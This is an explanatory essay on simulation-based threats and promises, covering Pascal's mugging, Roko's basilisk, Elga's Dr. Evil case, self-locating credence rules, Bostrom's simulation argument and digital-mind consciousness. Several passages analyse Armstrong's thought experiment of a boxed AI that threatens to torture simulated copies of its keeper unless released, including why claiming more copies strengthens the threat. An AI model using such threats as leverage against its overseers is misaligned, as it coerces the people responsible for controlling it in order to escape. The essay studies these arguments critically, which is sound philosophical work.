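# Simulation-based threats and promises from future superintelligences: the expected-value arguments behind them

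## What do these threats and promises claim?

A superintelligence is a machine that far exceeds the ablest people in practically every field. Since about 2007, philosophers and internet forum users have discussed arguments in which such a machine, or some other being with enough computing power, threatens you or promises you something. It would run minds on a computer, perhaps in enormous numbers, and treat them badly or well depending on what you do now. The arguments can work even if the threat is unlikely. Some rely on how much would be at stake if it were real. Others rely on the idea that, if someone has copied you often enough, you are probably one of the copies.

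A simulation here is a computer program that reproduces the workings of a brain and its surroundings closely enough that a mind results, though some dispute that one would. A simulated copy is a mind that runs on a computer and has experiences that, from the inside, you could not tell apart from your own.

Four cases show the range of these threats and promises. In the first, from the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Pascal's Mugging* (2007), a man demands five dollars and says that he will otherwise use "magic powers from outside the Matrix" to simulate and kill 3^^^^3 people. Yudkowsky chose the number for its size. Even 3^^^3, which is incomparably smaller, has more digits than anyone could write down with all the atoms in the known universe.

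*The Hour I First Believed*, a post on the blog Slate Star Codex, retells the second case, which is Stuart Armstrong's. An AI locked in a box can only compute and talk. It tells its keeper that five minutes ago it made a million conscious copies of him, that all are hearing this same message, and that it will torture the copies unless he lets it out.

Roko Mijic proposed the third in 2010 on the discussion forum LessWrong. He suggested that an otherwise benevolent future superintelligence might punish people who knew it could exist and did not help create it, for instance by tormenting simulations of them. Readers came to call this Roko's basilisk.

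The fourth is a promise. *The Hour I First Believed*, published on April Fools' Day and offered as speculation, describes a hypothetical superintelligence that simulates a thousand copies of a person at the moment of death. People who did what it wanted in life could then hope for a reward in the simulated world.

### The common form

All four rely on an ordinary way of making decisions. Your credence in a claim is your degree of belief in it, from 0 (certainly false) to 1 (certainly true). An act's expected value is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by that outcome's probability. Standard decision theory, as described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Pascal's Wager*, requires you to choose the act with the greatest expected value, which the entry calls expected utility.

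Suppose a refundable train ticket costs $70 and a non-refundable one costs $60. If you think there is a 1 in 10 chance you will cancel, the full refund has an expected value of 0.1 × $70 = $7. That is less than the extra $10, so the non-refundable ticket is the better buy. If the chance is 1 in 5, the refund is worth $14 in expectation, and the refundable ticket is the better buy even though you probably won't cancel.

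The threats and promises have the same shape with one more factor. Let complying cost you c. Let N be the number of minds affected and u what each of them stands to lose or gain. Let p be the probability of the claim, or more exactly the difference that complying makes: how much less likely the harm is, or how much more likely the reward, if you do as the speaker wants. Then the argument for complying is that

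p × N × u > c.

Suppose a stranger on a mountain path tells you that the water at the next hut has gone bad, and asks you to warn the fifty people (N) staying there. You give his story a credence (p) of 1 in 20. If it is true, your warning would spare each guest two days of illness (u), but the detour would lose you half a day. In days of happy life, the expected benefit of going is p × N × u = 0.05 × 50 × 2 = 5, which is more than the 0.5 you would lose, so you should go. If you then remember that the man is a notorious hoaxer and lower your credence to 1 in 1,000, the expected benefit falls to 0.1 days and you should skip the detour. With numbers of this size, your judgement of the speaker can change what you should do.

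Even a very unlikely promise can have a high expected value if the promised reward is large enough. *Pascal's mugging* (Bostrom, 2009) is a dialogue in which a mugger who has forgotten his gun offers Pascal a deal instead. He claims to have magical powers and promises to repay the contents of Pascal's wallet in happy days of life. Pascal values the money at one happy day. He puts the probability that the mugger has the powers and will keep his promise at one in 10 quadrillion (a quadrillion is a 1 followed by fifteen zeros). The mugger offers 1,000 quadrillion days, so the expected return is 100 days, a net gain of 99. Pascal can find no flaw in this reasoning and hands over his wallet.

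All of those days would go to Pascal, so N is 1 and u is vast. The product would be the same if 1,000 quadrillion people each stood to gain or lose one day. The mugger could also make a bigger threat. If he threatened 10^30 minds with the loss of one day each, and Pascal's credence stayed the same, the expected loss would be 10^14 days, or more than 270 billion years of happy life, against money worth one happy day to Pascal. Refusing would have the higher expected value only if Pascal's credence were below 1 in 10^30. Cases like this, in which a barely credible claim about a vast but finite payoff dominates the calculation, are called Pascal's mugging.

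### Two jobs for the number of minds

In the version of the boxed AI's conversation in *The Hour I First Believed*, the AI first tells its keeper that it will torture a million copies of him. The keeper answers that he does not much care about copies of himself, so for him u is zero and the number of copies makes no difference. The AI then says that it made the copies five minutes ago and that every one of them is hearing this message, and it asks how likely he thinks it is that he is the original. The number of copies, which at first only measured how many victims there would be, now matters to the keeper as evidence about whether he is a copy himself.

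When copies serve as evidence, their effect has a ceiling. With N copies and one original, and equal credence in being each of them, the probability of being a copy is N/(N + 1). For a million copies that is about 0.999999. The keeper also has to allow for the possibility that the AI is lying, so on the simplest reckoning his expected loss is

p × N/(N + 1) × u,

where p is his credence that the AI has done what it says and would carry out the threat, and u is what the torture would cost one person, himself. Raise the number of copies from a thousand to a trillion and this figure grows by about a tenth of one percent. There are rules on which the number of copies also bears on how credible the AI's story is in the first place, but even on those the probability of being a copy cannot pass 1.

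*The Hour I First Believed* also suggests a stranger reading, in which two identical streams of experience are one consciousness. The AI would then hold 99.9999% of the keeper inside its simulation as soon as it made the copies differ slightly from him. On this reading, the figure is a share of one person rather than a probability.

There is no such limit when N counts other victims or beneficiaries. Going from a thousand minds to a trillion multiplies the expected stakes by a billion if p stays the same, and the next speaker can always name a larger number. Yudkowsky's mugger relies only on your concern for the people he threatens to kill, and does not suggest that you might be one of them. *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again* (Balfour 2021) builds a mugging without magic, using plausible facts about the long-term future and the tiny chance that an everyday action affects what becomes of humanity.

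The basilisk and the posthumous reward rely mainly on the first use, since both concern your own fate. However, the ceiling limits only the probability, not u. An AI can make the stakes vast again without a large N by promising a single simulated person 1,000 quadrillion happy days, and this brings back whatever problems the mugging causes.

The two uses of simulation fail for different reasons. Someone who is sure he could not be a simulation has no reason to fear for himself when the boxed AI threatens him, but the mugger's threat can still move him if he cares about strangers and thinks simulated ones might be conscious. A thorough egoist would ignore the mugger's threat however many victims it involved, but the boxed AI can still worry him by asking whether he is one of the simulations.

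### How Pascal's wager differs

The mugging takes its name from an older argument by Blaise Pascal, the seventeenth-century French mathematician. In his notes, Pascal argued that you should wager that God exists, whether or not reason can prove it. He first considered a finite prize, writing that at even odds it would be imprudent not to stake one life for the chance of three. The expected return is ½ × 3 = 1.5 lives, which is more than the one staked. He then replaced the three lives with an infinity of happy life, which makes the expected return infinite at any nonzero probability of winning.

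The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reconstructs the resulting argument from three premises. The first is a table of payoffs, in which wagering for God brings infinite value if God exists and every other outcome is finite. The second is that rationality requires you to give God's existence some probability above zero, and the third that it requires you to maximize expected value. If p is your credence that God exists and f the finite value of wagering for God when there is none, the expected value of the wager is

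∞ × p + f × (1 − p) = ∞,

and the alternative comes to something finite. The size of p has dropped out. The Philosophers' Magazine's *Pascal's Wager* compares the prize to that of a lottery: if the prize is infinite, then so is the expected value of the ticket, however long the odds.

In Pascal's mugging, the expected value of paying always depends on p, Pascal's credence that the mugger will deliver. For any finite prize, a low enough credence makes refusal right, so the mugger has to ask Pascal for his credence before naming the prize. The finite argument is weaker than the infinite version in this one respect, but it avoids objections that seriously damage the infinite version.

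Tossing a coin to decide whether to wager for God has the same expected value as wagering outright, because half of infinity is infinity. The Stanford Encyclopedia points out that ignoring Pascal and going out for a hamburger also has the same expected value, as long as there is some chance that you will end up wagering for God anyway. If everything you might do is equally good, the argument no longer recommends anything. Bostrom's mugger avoids this problem because he promises a finite reward. Letting a coin decide whether to pay him has an expected value of 49.5 days, against 99 for paying him.

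The objection that there are many possible gods with incompatible demands is also somewhat weaker against these threats and promises. Yudkowsky thinks it easily answers Pascal's original wager, because infinite rewards are all the same size and one can argue that they cancel. Finite quantities cancel only if they are equal. Even a slight imbalance, multiplied by a number like 3^^^^3, gives an overwhelming reason to favor one side.

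So even well-founded doubts about infinity do not defeat the mugging, as the EA Forum's *Pascal's mugging* also notes. Bostrom's Pascal admits just before he gives in that he has begun to wonder about infinite values, and the mugger assures him that his own powers are "strictly finite". The mugging and the wager are not entirely distinct, since philosophers also study finite versions of the wager, as Hájek and Jackson do in *Pascalian Expectations and Explorations*.

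### What has to be true

Anyone who thinks you should comply relies on six premises. The first three and the fifth affect p, and the second also determines how N and u combine.

1. The minds can be made. Someone must have a machine that can run them and, where the minds are copies of you, enough information about you to do it. An early commenter on Yudkowsky's post objected that no machine can simulate even one person. That was a fair description of the world and it is a reason for a low credence, but the argument survives on whatever credence is left over.

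2. The minds matter. Harm to a simulated person has to be a real harm, and harm to a million of them has to be something like a million times worse than harm to one. The boxed AI needs the first half of this as much as the mugger does: if simulations have no experiences, then you, who are having some, are not a simulation.

3. Whoever makes the threat or promise would keep it. The same commenter noted that the mugger might kill his victims even after you pay, or spare them if you don't. Bostrom's Pascal is surprisingly generous here. Between one in a quadrillion for the powers and one in 10 quadrillion for the whole story, he is allowing a 1-in-10 chance that a man who really had such powers would honour the deal.

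4. Credence does not shrink as fast as the stakes grow. If p fell in proportion to 1/N, then p × N would stay the same however large N became, and naming a bigger number would gain the mugger nothing. Early in the dialogue Pascal reasons along these lines. He gives 1 in 1,000 to getting 100 livres back and a much lower chance to getting 20,000, since he doubts that the man has that much money. He has stopped doing so by the time the offers reach the quadrillions.

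5. Opposite possibilities do not cancel. Perhaps refusing saves the simulated people and paying dooms them. Another objection under Yudkowsky's post was that typing the letters QWERTYUIOP could, for all anyone knows, cause limitless suffering somewhere outside our world, and nobody refrains from typing them. One reply was that people keep their word more often than chance would predict, so that the mugger's having said it tips the balance a little. With a large enough N, a little is all he needs.

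6. Expected value should decide. One can grant every number in the calculation and still refuse to act on the result. Yudkowsky wrote that he would sooner question his grasp of "rationality" than give a mugger five dollars on these grounds, and he admitted that he had no satisfactory account of where the reasoning goes wrong.

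## If you may have been copied, how likely is it that you are the copy?

You can know everything about what the world is like and still not know where you are in it. In an example from the philosopher John Perry, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Locating Beliefs*, an amnesiac named Rudolf Lingens is lost in the Stanford library. He reads a biography of himself and a detailed account of the library, but he still does not know that he is Lingens or that he is in that library. He lacks a self-locating belief, which is a belief about which individual you are or what time it is now.

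The keeper of the boxed AI has the same problem. Even if he knew how many copies of him there were, he would still have to decide how likely it is that he is one of them.

### Dr. Evil and his duplicate

The best-known case of this kind comes from philosopher Adam Elga's *Defeating Dr. Evil with self-locating belief* (2004). Dr. Evil sits in an impregnable battlestation on the moon and plans to destroy the Earth with a bomb. The Philosophy Defense Force writes to tell him that it has created a duplicate of him, called Dup, and put him in a replica of the battlestation. Dup's experiences are at every moment indistinguishable from Dr. Evil's, so Dup is reading the same message. If Dup does what amounts to surrendering within ten minutes, the Force will treat him well. Otherwise it will torture him. Dr. Evil knows that the Force never sends false or misleading messages.

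He might dismiss this because he is sure that he is Dr. Evil and doesn't care what happens to duplicates. Dup will be just as sure, but wrong. Or he might reason that Dr. Evil and Dup are both in the state he is in, so he can't tell which of them he is, and his plans are not worth the risk of torture. Elga argues that only the second way of reasoning is correct.

Dr. Evil's memory of his childhood doesn't show that he isn't Dup, because Dup seems to remember it too. Elga compares his situation to that of O'Leary, a man spending the night in the trunk of his car. O'Leary knows that he will wake briefly at 1:00 and again at 2:00, and that by 2:00 he will have forgotten the earlier waking. When he wakes at 1:00 he remembers no earlier waking, but that is no reason to think it is 1:00, because he would remember none at 2:00 either.

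Elga thinks Dr. Evil can still trust his memories as a record of what happened to Dr. Evil, while doubting that it happened to *him*. Similarly, someone who had just received transplanted memories of holding a one-eyed teddy bear could be confident that somebody else once held that bear.

Under Elga's indifference principle, you should give equal credence to being each of the individuals in the same possible world who have the same apparent memories as you and whose experiences feel just the same as yours. Dr. Evil should therefore think it as likely that he is Dup as that he is Dr. Evil. Surrendering loses him his plans only if he is Dr. Evil, and it spares him torture only if he is Dup. Since the two are equally likely, he should surrender if the torture would be worse for him than losing the plans.

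The principle would be absurd if it were not restricted to one possible world. You would have to think it as likely as not that you are a brain in a vat, merely because a brain in a vat has your experiences in some possible world. Elga allows you to give very little credence to a hypothesis on which most of what you believe about the world is false. The case changes if you already believe that duplicates of you exist. Elga borrows a story from the philosopher Hartry Field in which a maintenance man, dusting brains in vats, notices that they are all running a program labelled "maintenance man dusts brains in vats". If the man is confident that many of them are in exactly his state, he should be confident that he is one of them. That hypothesis is consistent with everything he believes about what the world contains.

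Elga is "not entirely comfortable" with where this leads. Dr. Evil could have protected himself by filling his battlestation with brains in the same state as his own and arranging for any that surrendered to be tortured. With 300 such brains, his credence in being Dup would fall from 1/2 to 1/302, and he should not surrender. The Force could respond by creating thousands of brains that face torture for *not* surrendering, and Dr. Evil could respond with millions more of his own. Elga dislikes the thought that the fate of the Earth could depend on such a "brain race", but he does not give up the principle.

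### Does anything force the even split?

Elga does not just appeal to symmetry. He tries to derive the even split from claims about a coin.

A man named Al goes to sleep knowing that researchers will duplicate him overnight, and that he and the duplicate will wake in indistinguishable states. The researchers also toss a coin with a 10% chance of heads, but they duplicate Al whatever the result. Elga makes three claims about Al's credence in heads when he wakes.

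1. It should be 10%, because Al knew the chance beforehand and has learned nothing new about the toss.
2. It should still be 10% on the supposition that he is Al, because the toss has no bearing on who he is.
3. It should also be 10% on the supposition that *either* he is Al and the coin landed heads, *or* he is the duplicate and it landed tails.

Let a be Al's credence that he is Al. Claims 1 and 2 imply that he gives 0.1a to being Al with the coin heads, and 0.9(1 − a) to being the duplicate with the coin tails. Claim 3 then requires that

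0.1a / [0.1a + 0.9(1 − a)] = 0.1,

and the only solution is a = ½.

Claim 3 is the controversial one. Elga defends it with a variant in which the researchers let only one of the two wake up, Al if the coin lands heads and the duplicate if it lands tails. The other stays in a coma. Whoever wakes is in the position that claim 3 describes. According to Elga, he has neither gained nor lost information about the toss, so his credence in heads should stay at 10%. If he could trust his memories of being Al, he should be relieved to have escaped the coma. But Al could have predicted the night before that whoever woke up would feel entitled to that relief, however the coin landed.

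Azhar, Guth and Namjoo (2021), in *A Bayesian View on the Dr. Evil Scenario*, object that this argument is circular. In their view, Al has lost relevant information, because he is no longer sure who he is, and gained some, because he now knows that his identity and the toss are correlated. Suppose that, before taking account of who was allowed to wake, he thought it 90% likely that he was Al. The left-hand side of the equation is then 0.09/(0.09 + 0.09), so his credence in heads should rise from 10% to 50%. It stays at 10% only if he began 50% confident that he was Al, which is what Elga set out to prove. He could begin at 90%, or at any other credence, without inconsistency.

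When they raised this with Elga by email, he replied that claim 3 could serve as an undefended premise if it appeals to people for reasons other than a prior belief in the indifference principle. He finds it appealing for such reasons and they don't, but they all agree that intelligent people may differ about it.

Azhar and colleagues also think Dr. Evil ought to surrender, and they consider equal credence a very reasonable default when there is no reason to favour either hypothesis. They deny only that it is a logical mistake to assign different probabilities. Even if Dr. Evil is 90% confident that he is the original, he should still surrender if the torture would be more than nine times as bad for him as losing his plans.

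Weatherson (2005), in *Should We Respond to Evil With Indifference?*, also argues against the default. He uses the distinction between risk and uncertainty drawn by the economists Frank Knight and John Maynard Keynes. A roulette player faces risk, because she has good reason to assign a particular probability to each slot. The price of copper in twenty years is a matter of uncertainty, because nobody has good reason to assign particular probabilities to it. Weatherson objects that giving "I am Dup" a probability of exactly ½, just because nothing counts for or against it, turns ignorance into a precise guide to action.

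Weatherson gives an example in which new information leaves someone unable to assign a probability to a die roll. Mack bets on one of six horses by rolling a fair die. Jane knows this, but she knows nothing about horses. At first she can give a credence of 1/6 to the die having landed on 2. Then she hears a party next door and realises that Mack has won. She now knows that the die landed on 2 only if the second horse won, and she has no probability for that. Weatherson thinks something similar happens to Al when only one of the two wakes up. The coin landed heads only if he is Al, and he has no probability for that either.

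He suggests using a range of credences instead. Symmetry still requires the range for being Dr. Evil to match the range for being Dup, but both 0.2 to 0.8 and 0 to 1 meet that requirement. If the range is 0.2 to 0.8, surrendering is better at every point in it when the torture is more than four times as bad as losing the plans. If the range is 0 to 1, surrendering is not better at every point, however bad the torture is, because the range includes certainty that he is Dr. Evil.

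Weatherson also argues that indifference leads to paradox when there are infinitely many duplicates. If each has a serial number and you give equal credence to every number, each must get zero. Those credences add up to zero, even though you are certain to have one of the numbers. He admits that the argument is not conclusive, since some mathematicians have thought that probabilities need not add up over infinite lists. The argument also has little direct bearing on a threat involving a million copies, though he constructs a related puzzle from the mere possibility of infinitely many. Azhar and colleagues note that another philosopher, Bradley, has defended Elga's principle against Weatherson at length.

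A more radical view is that there is no right answer. Adlam (2024), in *Against Self-Location*, argues that purely self-locating credences encode our practical goals, and that rationality never compels us to set them in a particular way. To see how this might work, suppose the keeper and a million copies hear the same message. They all think alike, so they will all do the same thing. He should act as though he were probably a copy if he wants things to go well for as many of them as possible, but as though he were the original if he wants things to go well for the original. If Adlam is right, the AI can't use the number of copies to frighten a keeper who doesn't care about them.

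Few people who worry about these threats would find that reassuring. If a million people are in your exact position and all but one are about to suffer, it is hard to believe that your fear is just a matter of what you care about. Still, the even split seems to be a good default, though logic doesn't require it.

### When the copies may not exist

Dr. Evil is certain that Dup exists, but the keeper of a boxed AI has only the AI's word that copies of him exist. In Stuart Armstrong's original 2010 version, the AI has not even made the copies yet. It tells its keeper, Dave, that it will create them only if he refuses to let it out. Each copy would then relive Dave's last five minutes, and the AI would torture any copy that also refused.

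The indifference principle applies even though the copies come later, just as it applies to O'Leary's two awakenings, which happen at different times. But the timing creates a puzzle. If Dave lets the AI out, an honest AI never makes the copies, so he must have been the original all along. He therefore has grounds for thinking he is a copy only if he is going to refuse. The puzzle disappears if the AI says it has already made the copies, so the discussion below assumes that version and sets aside whether the copies would be conscious.

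Let q be the keeper's credence, before he asks who he is, that N copies exist. With probability 1 − q, the AI is lying and he is the only person who could be having this experience. With probability q, there are N + 1 such people, and N of them are copies. The indifference principle determines how he should divide his credence *within* the world that has copies, but not how much credence that world should get. Philosophers have proposed two rules for assigning that credence.

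The self-sampling rule fixes the probability of each possible world first, and then divides it equally among the observers in that world who could be you. The world with copies keeps its probability of q, and copies make up N/(N + 1) of the people in it. The keeper's credence that he is a copy is therefore

qN/(N + 1).

The self-indication rule is similar, except that worlds with more observers who could be you first gain probability in proportion to their number. The world with copies now has a weight of q(N + 1), and the world without them has a weight of (1 − q) × 1. These add up to qN + 1. Copies account for qN of the total, so the keeper's credence that he is one of them is

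qN/(qN + 1).

The two formulas agree when q is 1, as it is for Dr. Evil, but give different results when the speaker is probably lying. Here is what they give if the keeper thinks there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the AI is telling the truth.

| Copies claimed (N) | Self-sampling rule | Self-indication rule |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0005 | 0.001 |
| 1,000 | 0.000999 | 0.5 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.000999999 | 0.999 |

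Suppose the AI claims to have made a million copies, and two keepers each start with a credence of 0.001 that the copies exist. The keeper who uses the self-sampling rule should be almost sure he is the original, while the one who uses the self-indication rule should be almost sure he is a copy. Under the self-sampling rule, the probability of being a copy can't exceed q however many copies there are, so the AI gains practically nothing by claiming more. Under the self-indication rule, the AI has a strong reason to claim more. The keeper should think he is more likely than not a copy once N exceeds 1/q, unless he believes the AI less as the number it claims grows. With a million copies, this rule also raises his credence that the copies exist from 0.001 to about 0.999, so he should conclude that the AI is probably telling the truth.

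Many people find that last step hard to accept, and Nick Bostrom illustrates it with a well-known example called the presumptuous philosopher. Physicists have narrowed the candidates for a final theory down to two, which fit the evidence equally well, but one implies a trillion times as many observers as the other. The physicists are about to run a simple experiment to decide between the theories. A philosopher who follows the self-indication rule tells them not to bother, because the theory with more observers is already about a trillion times more likely to be true. It seems wrong that anyone could learn this without running the experiment, and just as wrong that a stranger's story about copies should become more credible because he put more copies in it.

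But the self-sampling rule also has a strange consequence. Suppose an honest AI tells the keeper that it will toss a fair coin tomorrow and, if it lands heads, make a million copies of him as he is today. It also tells him that he is the original. On the self-sampling rule, his credence in heads should fall to about one in a million, because if the coin were going to land heads, he would almost certainly have been one of the copies. So he can be nearly certain how a fair coin will land before anyone tosses it. On the self-indication rule, his credence in heads stays at ½.

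Nobody has found a rule that everyone accepts. The self-indication rule has firm defenders, and Elga's 2025 reading list for *Decision Theory*, a Princeton seminar, includes Adelstein's paper "Alternatives to the self-indication assumption are doomed". Dismissing the boxed AI because it is probably lying works under the self-sampling rule, but under the self-indication rule the AI can overcome any fixed doubt by claiming a large enough number of copies.

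### What if nobody has threatened you?

You might be simulated even if no one has ever told you so. Nick Bostrom's simulation argument, which he published in 2003, concerns ancestor simulations, in which an advanced civilization simulates people like its own forebears. He concludes that at least one of three things is true:

- Almost all civilizations at our stage die out before they can run such simulations.
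- Almost none of the civilizations that can run them do so in any number.
- We are almost certainly living in a simulation.

The arithmetic resembles the keeper's. Let f be the fraction of civilizations that run ancestor simulations, and let N be the average number each of them runs. If simulated and unsimulated histories contain about the same number of people, then the simulated share of all people like us is fN/(fN + 1). If one civilization in a thousand runs a million simulations, the share is 99.9%. This has the same form as the self-indication formula, but f is a fraction of actual civilizations rather than someone's credence in a story, so Bostrom doesn't need the self-indication rule. If the simulated share is not close to 1, then fN must be small, so one of the first two alternatives is true.

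N could be very large. Bostrom estimated that a computer with the mass of a planet could simulate the entire mental history of humankind in one second with less than a millionth of its processing power.

Moving from the share of people who are simulated to your own chance of being simulated takes another indifference step. If you know that a fraction x of people with experiences like ours are simulated, and you have no information about whether you are one of them, then your credence that you are simulated should be x. This covers more people than Elga's principle, since most simulated people will have lives quite different from yours. Weatherson (2003), in *Are You a Sim?*, objects that when you have particular information about whether you belong to a group, you should rely on that information rather than the group's size. For instance, you might think you know that you have real eyeballs.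 Bostrom and David Chalmers have replied that people in a rich enough simulation have real eyeballs too, though theirs are ultimately made of something different.

The premise about what share of people are simulated is also hard to support. If you are in a simulation yourself, you have little evidence about how many people live outside it. Bostrom gives only about a one-in-three credence to the simulated share being high, and he does not claim to have shown that we are simulated. Thomas's *Simulation Expectation* (2021, published in *Erkenntnis* in 2024) avoids this problem by considering only what you should expect *supposing that you are not simulated*.

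In Thomas's worked example, if you are not simulated, there is a 90% chance that no simulated people exist and a 10% chance that there are 100 of them for every unsimulated person. The expected ratio of simulated to unsimulated people is then 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × 100 = 10. Thomas proves that, given a natural assumption linking credences to frequencies, the odds that you are simulated must be at least 10 to 1. If the case where you are unsimulated and no simulated people exist has 9 units of probability, the case where you are unsimulated and many simulated people exist has 1 unit. In a world with 100 simulated people for each unsimulated one, you are 100 times likelier to be simulated than not, so the case where you are simulated has 100 units. The odds that you are simulated are therefore 100 to 10, or 10 to 1.

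Thomas's result also helps to explain why the boxed AI is so hard to dismiss. Suppose the keeper concedes that, if he is the original, there is one chance in a thousand that the AI really made a million copies of him. The expected ratio of copies to originals is then 1,000, so the odds that he is a copy must be at least 1,000 to 1. Under the self-sampling rule, he would have to reject that estimate. He can give the story one chance in a thousand before he considers who he is, but if he supposes he is the original, he has to cut that to about one in a billion.

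Thomas thinks his argument is troubling but not decisive. One difficulty is that we seem to know that our universe is vast and mostly lifeless. If we do know this, it is good evidence that we are not simulated, because simulating a small inhabited region and faking the rest would take fewer resources. Thomas suggests in reply that our evidence may only be that the universe *looks* vast and lifeless, as it would in a simulation too.

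He also rejects the common idea that finding lots of simulations would make it more likely that you are in one. Suppose people in the original world run 100 simulated worlds, and each of those runs 100 more, which run none. About 99% of all the worlds then contain no simulations. If you find a lab full of simulations in your own world, you know that you are not in one of those. That leaves 101 worlds, one of which is the original, so your chance of living in the original world rises from 1 in 10,101 to 1 in 101. You are still probably simulated, but the discovery has made it less likely. Thomas allows that things could be different if the simulations in the lab contained exact duplicates of you, which would put you in Dr. Evil's position.

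Bostrom's argument could give you a reason to think you are simulated, even if you don't trust anyone who says so. But it doesn't establish who runs the simulation, what they want from you, or whether they would reward or punish you for anything. Someone who wants to use it to threaten you into obeying still has to give you a reason to believe that what you do affects what happens to you.

### What would a copy have to share with you?

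Elga's principle applies only to people whose apparent memories and present experiences are the same as yours. If your experience includes anything that a simulated person's lacks, you can't be that person, even if he has your name, your job and a rough version of your past. Suppose the keeper's desk has a scratch that the AI doesn't know about. Copies that see a smooth desk may well wonder whether they are the original, but a keeper who sees the scratch can rule out being any of them.

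Weatherson shows that even "indistinguishable" needs a careful definition. Imagine a thousand duplicates in a thousand coloured rooms, each so close in colour to the next that nobody could tell them apart. If you must give equal credence to being in any two neighbouring rooms, then you must give the same credence to all thousand. But you can see that your walls are green, so you know you are not in a red room. Weatherson suggests counting two people as being in the same state only if exactly the same states are indistinguishable from both. This stricter requirement is harder for a would-be simulator to meet.

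The Philosophy Defense Force had to reproduce Dr. Evil's memories, his battlestation and everything he saw and felt from moment to moment. An AI that has only exchanged text with its keeper would know what he typed, but not what he had for breakfast or how his chair feels. A superintelligence working long after your death might have your letters, photographs and medical records, but it would have to fill in whatever they left out, and the number of ways to do that grows very quickly with the number of missing details. Suppose it can't work out 100 yes-or-no details of your present state from the records, and each is equally likely to go either way. If it fills them in at random, only one copy in 2^100, or about one in 10^30, will match you exactly, so even a million copies would almost certainly not include a match.

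In both of the keeper's formulas, then, N has to be the number of copies that match him, not the number the AI has made. Thomas faces the same limit. If you count only simulated people who share all of your evidence, he says, there are unlikely to be many of them, or perhaps any, even if there are a vast number of simulated worlds. He therefore counts everyone living on a minor variant of twenty-first-century Earth, and then has to argue that the finer details of your life, such as your name and address, are irrelevant to whether you are simulated. That broader count doesn't work for a threat against copies of *you*, because those copies have to match you in the finer details too.

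A simulator could invent a keeper from scratch, with false memories of a childhood, instead of copying a real person. Nothing in your experience rules out that you are such an invention. But no original would then share your state, so you can't use the indifference principle to divide your credence between being the original and being the copy. You are left with the ordinary sceptical worry that most of what you believe about your life is false, and Elga thinks you may reasonably give that very little credence. His own case depends on Dr. Evil being confident that nobody can fabricate memories from scratch. If somebody could, Dr. Evil would also have to ask why he should trust his memory that the Philosophy Defense Force never lies.

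## Would simulated minds be conscious, and do their numbers add up?

Torturing a million simulated people is terrible only if they feel it. Perhaps a computer could model everything that happens in a man's brain when he burns his hand, and produce the right screams, without anybody being in pain. Someone who takes the threats seriously has to assume otherwise, usually by accepting substrate independence, the claim that experience doesn't require any particular material, so a machine running the right computation would have it too. Bostrom relied on this claim in his 2003 simulation argument. Bostrom and Shulman endorse it in *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society* (2023), quoting Bostrom's remark that silicon processors "could in principle do the trick as well".

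The promises also depend on simulated minds being conscious, since a simulated paradise is worthless if nobody is there to enjoy it. A promise to reward you after your death further requires that the simulated person be you, and not just someone who remembers your life. Bostrom and Shulman think you could survive as a simulation of your brain, much as you would survive a coma. If you disagree, you could accept that the simulated person will be happy and still see no benefit to yourself.

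### Could a computer have experiences?

The best-known argument that a simulated mind could be conscious comes from Chalmers (1995), in *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia*. Suppose surgeons replace Joe's neurons one at a time with silicon chips that respond to every input exactly as the neurons would have. His behaviour can't change, because every part of his brain still does the same job. If the silicon brain has no experiences, Joe's must have disappeared along the way. It is hard to believe that they all vanished when one neuron was replaced. But if they faded gradually, halfway through Joe might see only a tepid pink while insisting that he sees bright red. Chalmers thinks it very implausible that a rational person who is paying attention could be so wrong about his own experience. He concludes that experience depends on how a brain is organized, not on what it is made of.

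The philosopher John Searle imagined a more horrible outcome. As the chips go in, you realize you are going blind. You want to cry out, but you hear your own voice calmly telling the doctors that you see a red object. But it is hard to say what in your brain would be producing the panic when every part of it is working as it would in someone who sees normally.

The neuroscientist Anil Seth collects several objections to the replacement argument in *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism* (2025). One, from the philosopher Ned Block, is that the argument assumes its conclusion. If experience depends on living tissue, then Joe's experience does change, but he might not notice, because experience can change without the change itself being experienced.

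Another objection is that nobody could make the chips. Neurons use nitric oxide as a signal, and it diffuses freely through cell membranes, so a silicon brain would have to detect it in an unmanageable number of places. Some neurons also seem to fire partly to protect themselves from harmful by-products of their own metabolism, and a chip has no metabolism. If the chips can't do exactly what the neurons did, Joe's behaviour will change as they go in, so it is no longer puzzling that his experience could change too. Seth claims only that these objections make substrate independence unsafe to assume, not that they disprove it.

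A superintelligence might avoid the problem with chips by simulating the whole brain in software, including its nitric oxide. Seth, in *The Mythology Of Conscious AI*, replies that a simulated rainstorm doesn't make anything wet. Simulating something reproduces it only if it is itself a computation, as when one calculator simulates another and really does add the numbers. More detail therefore wouldn't make a simulated brain conscious unless consciousness is itself a kind of computation. Seth thinks it more likely that consciousness depends on being alive. In his view, emotions and moods come from predictions the brain makes about the state of its body in order to keep the body alive, and staying alive involves the chemistry of every cell. He admits that he has no conclusive argument and that his is a minority view.

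In *Defining Biological Naturalism*, Kleiner objects that most of the properties Seth points to may not be unique to living things. If so, engineers might one day build them into a machine. But Mogensen notes in *How to Resist the Fading Qualia Argument* that you could accept Chalmers's conclusion and still doubt that computers can be conscious, because perhaps only neurons and similar cells can be organized in the right way.

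Chalmers gives a good reason to think that a perfect functional copy of a brain would be conscious, but not that a digital computer could be such a copy. Seth gives good reasons to doubt that a computer could be one, but he doesn't show that it's impossible.

### What do experts think?

For *Futures with Digital Minds*, Caviola and Saad (2025) surveyed 67 people in February and March 2025, including researchers on digital minds, AI experts, philosophers and professional forecasters. They defined a digital mind as a computer system capable of subjective experience, and asked participants to consider only those whose capacity to fare well or badly was at least roughly as great as a human's. The median answers were as follows.

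| Claim about digital minds | Median probability |
|---|---|
| They are possible in principle | 90% |
| Someone will create one at some point | 73% |
| One will exist by 2030 | 20% |
| One will exist by 2040 | 40% |
| One will exist by 2050 | 50% |
| One will exist by 2100 | 65% |

The participants thought brain simulations were the most likely systems to be capable of experience, though they expected the first digital minds to come from machine learning. When they were asked to assume that the first digital minds appear by 2040, their median estimate was that within five years digital minds would together have as much capacity for welfare as a billion humans. They disagreed about whether the lives of digital minds would be good or bad on balance. Most doubted that a computer without experiences could have any welfare, so few would think you could harm an unconscious simulation by, for example,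 frustrating its goals.

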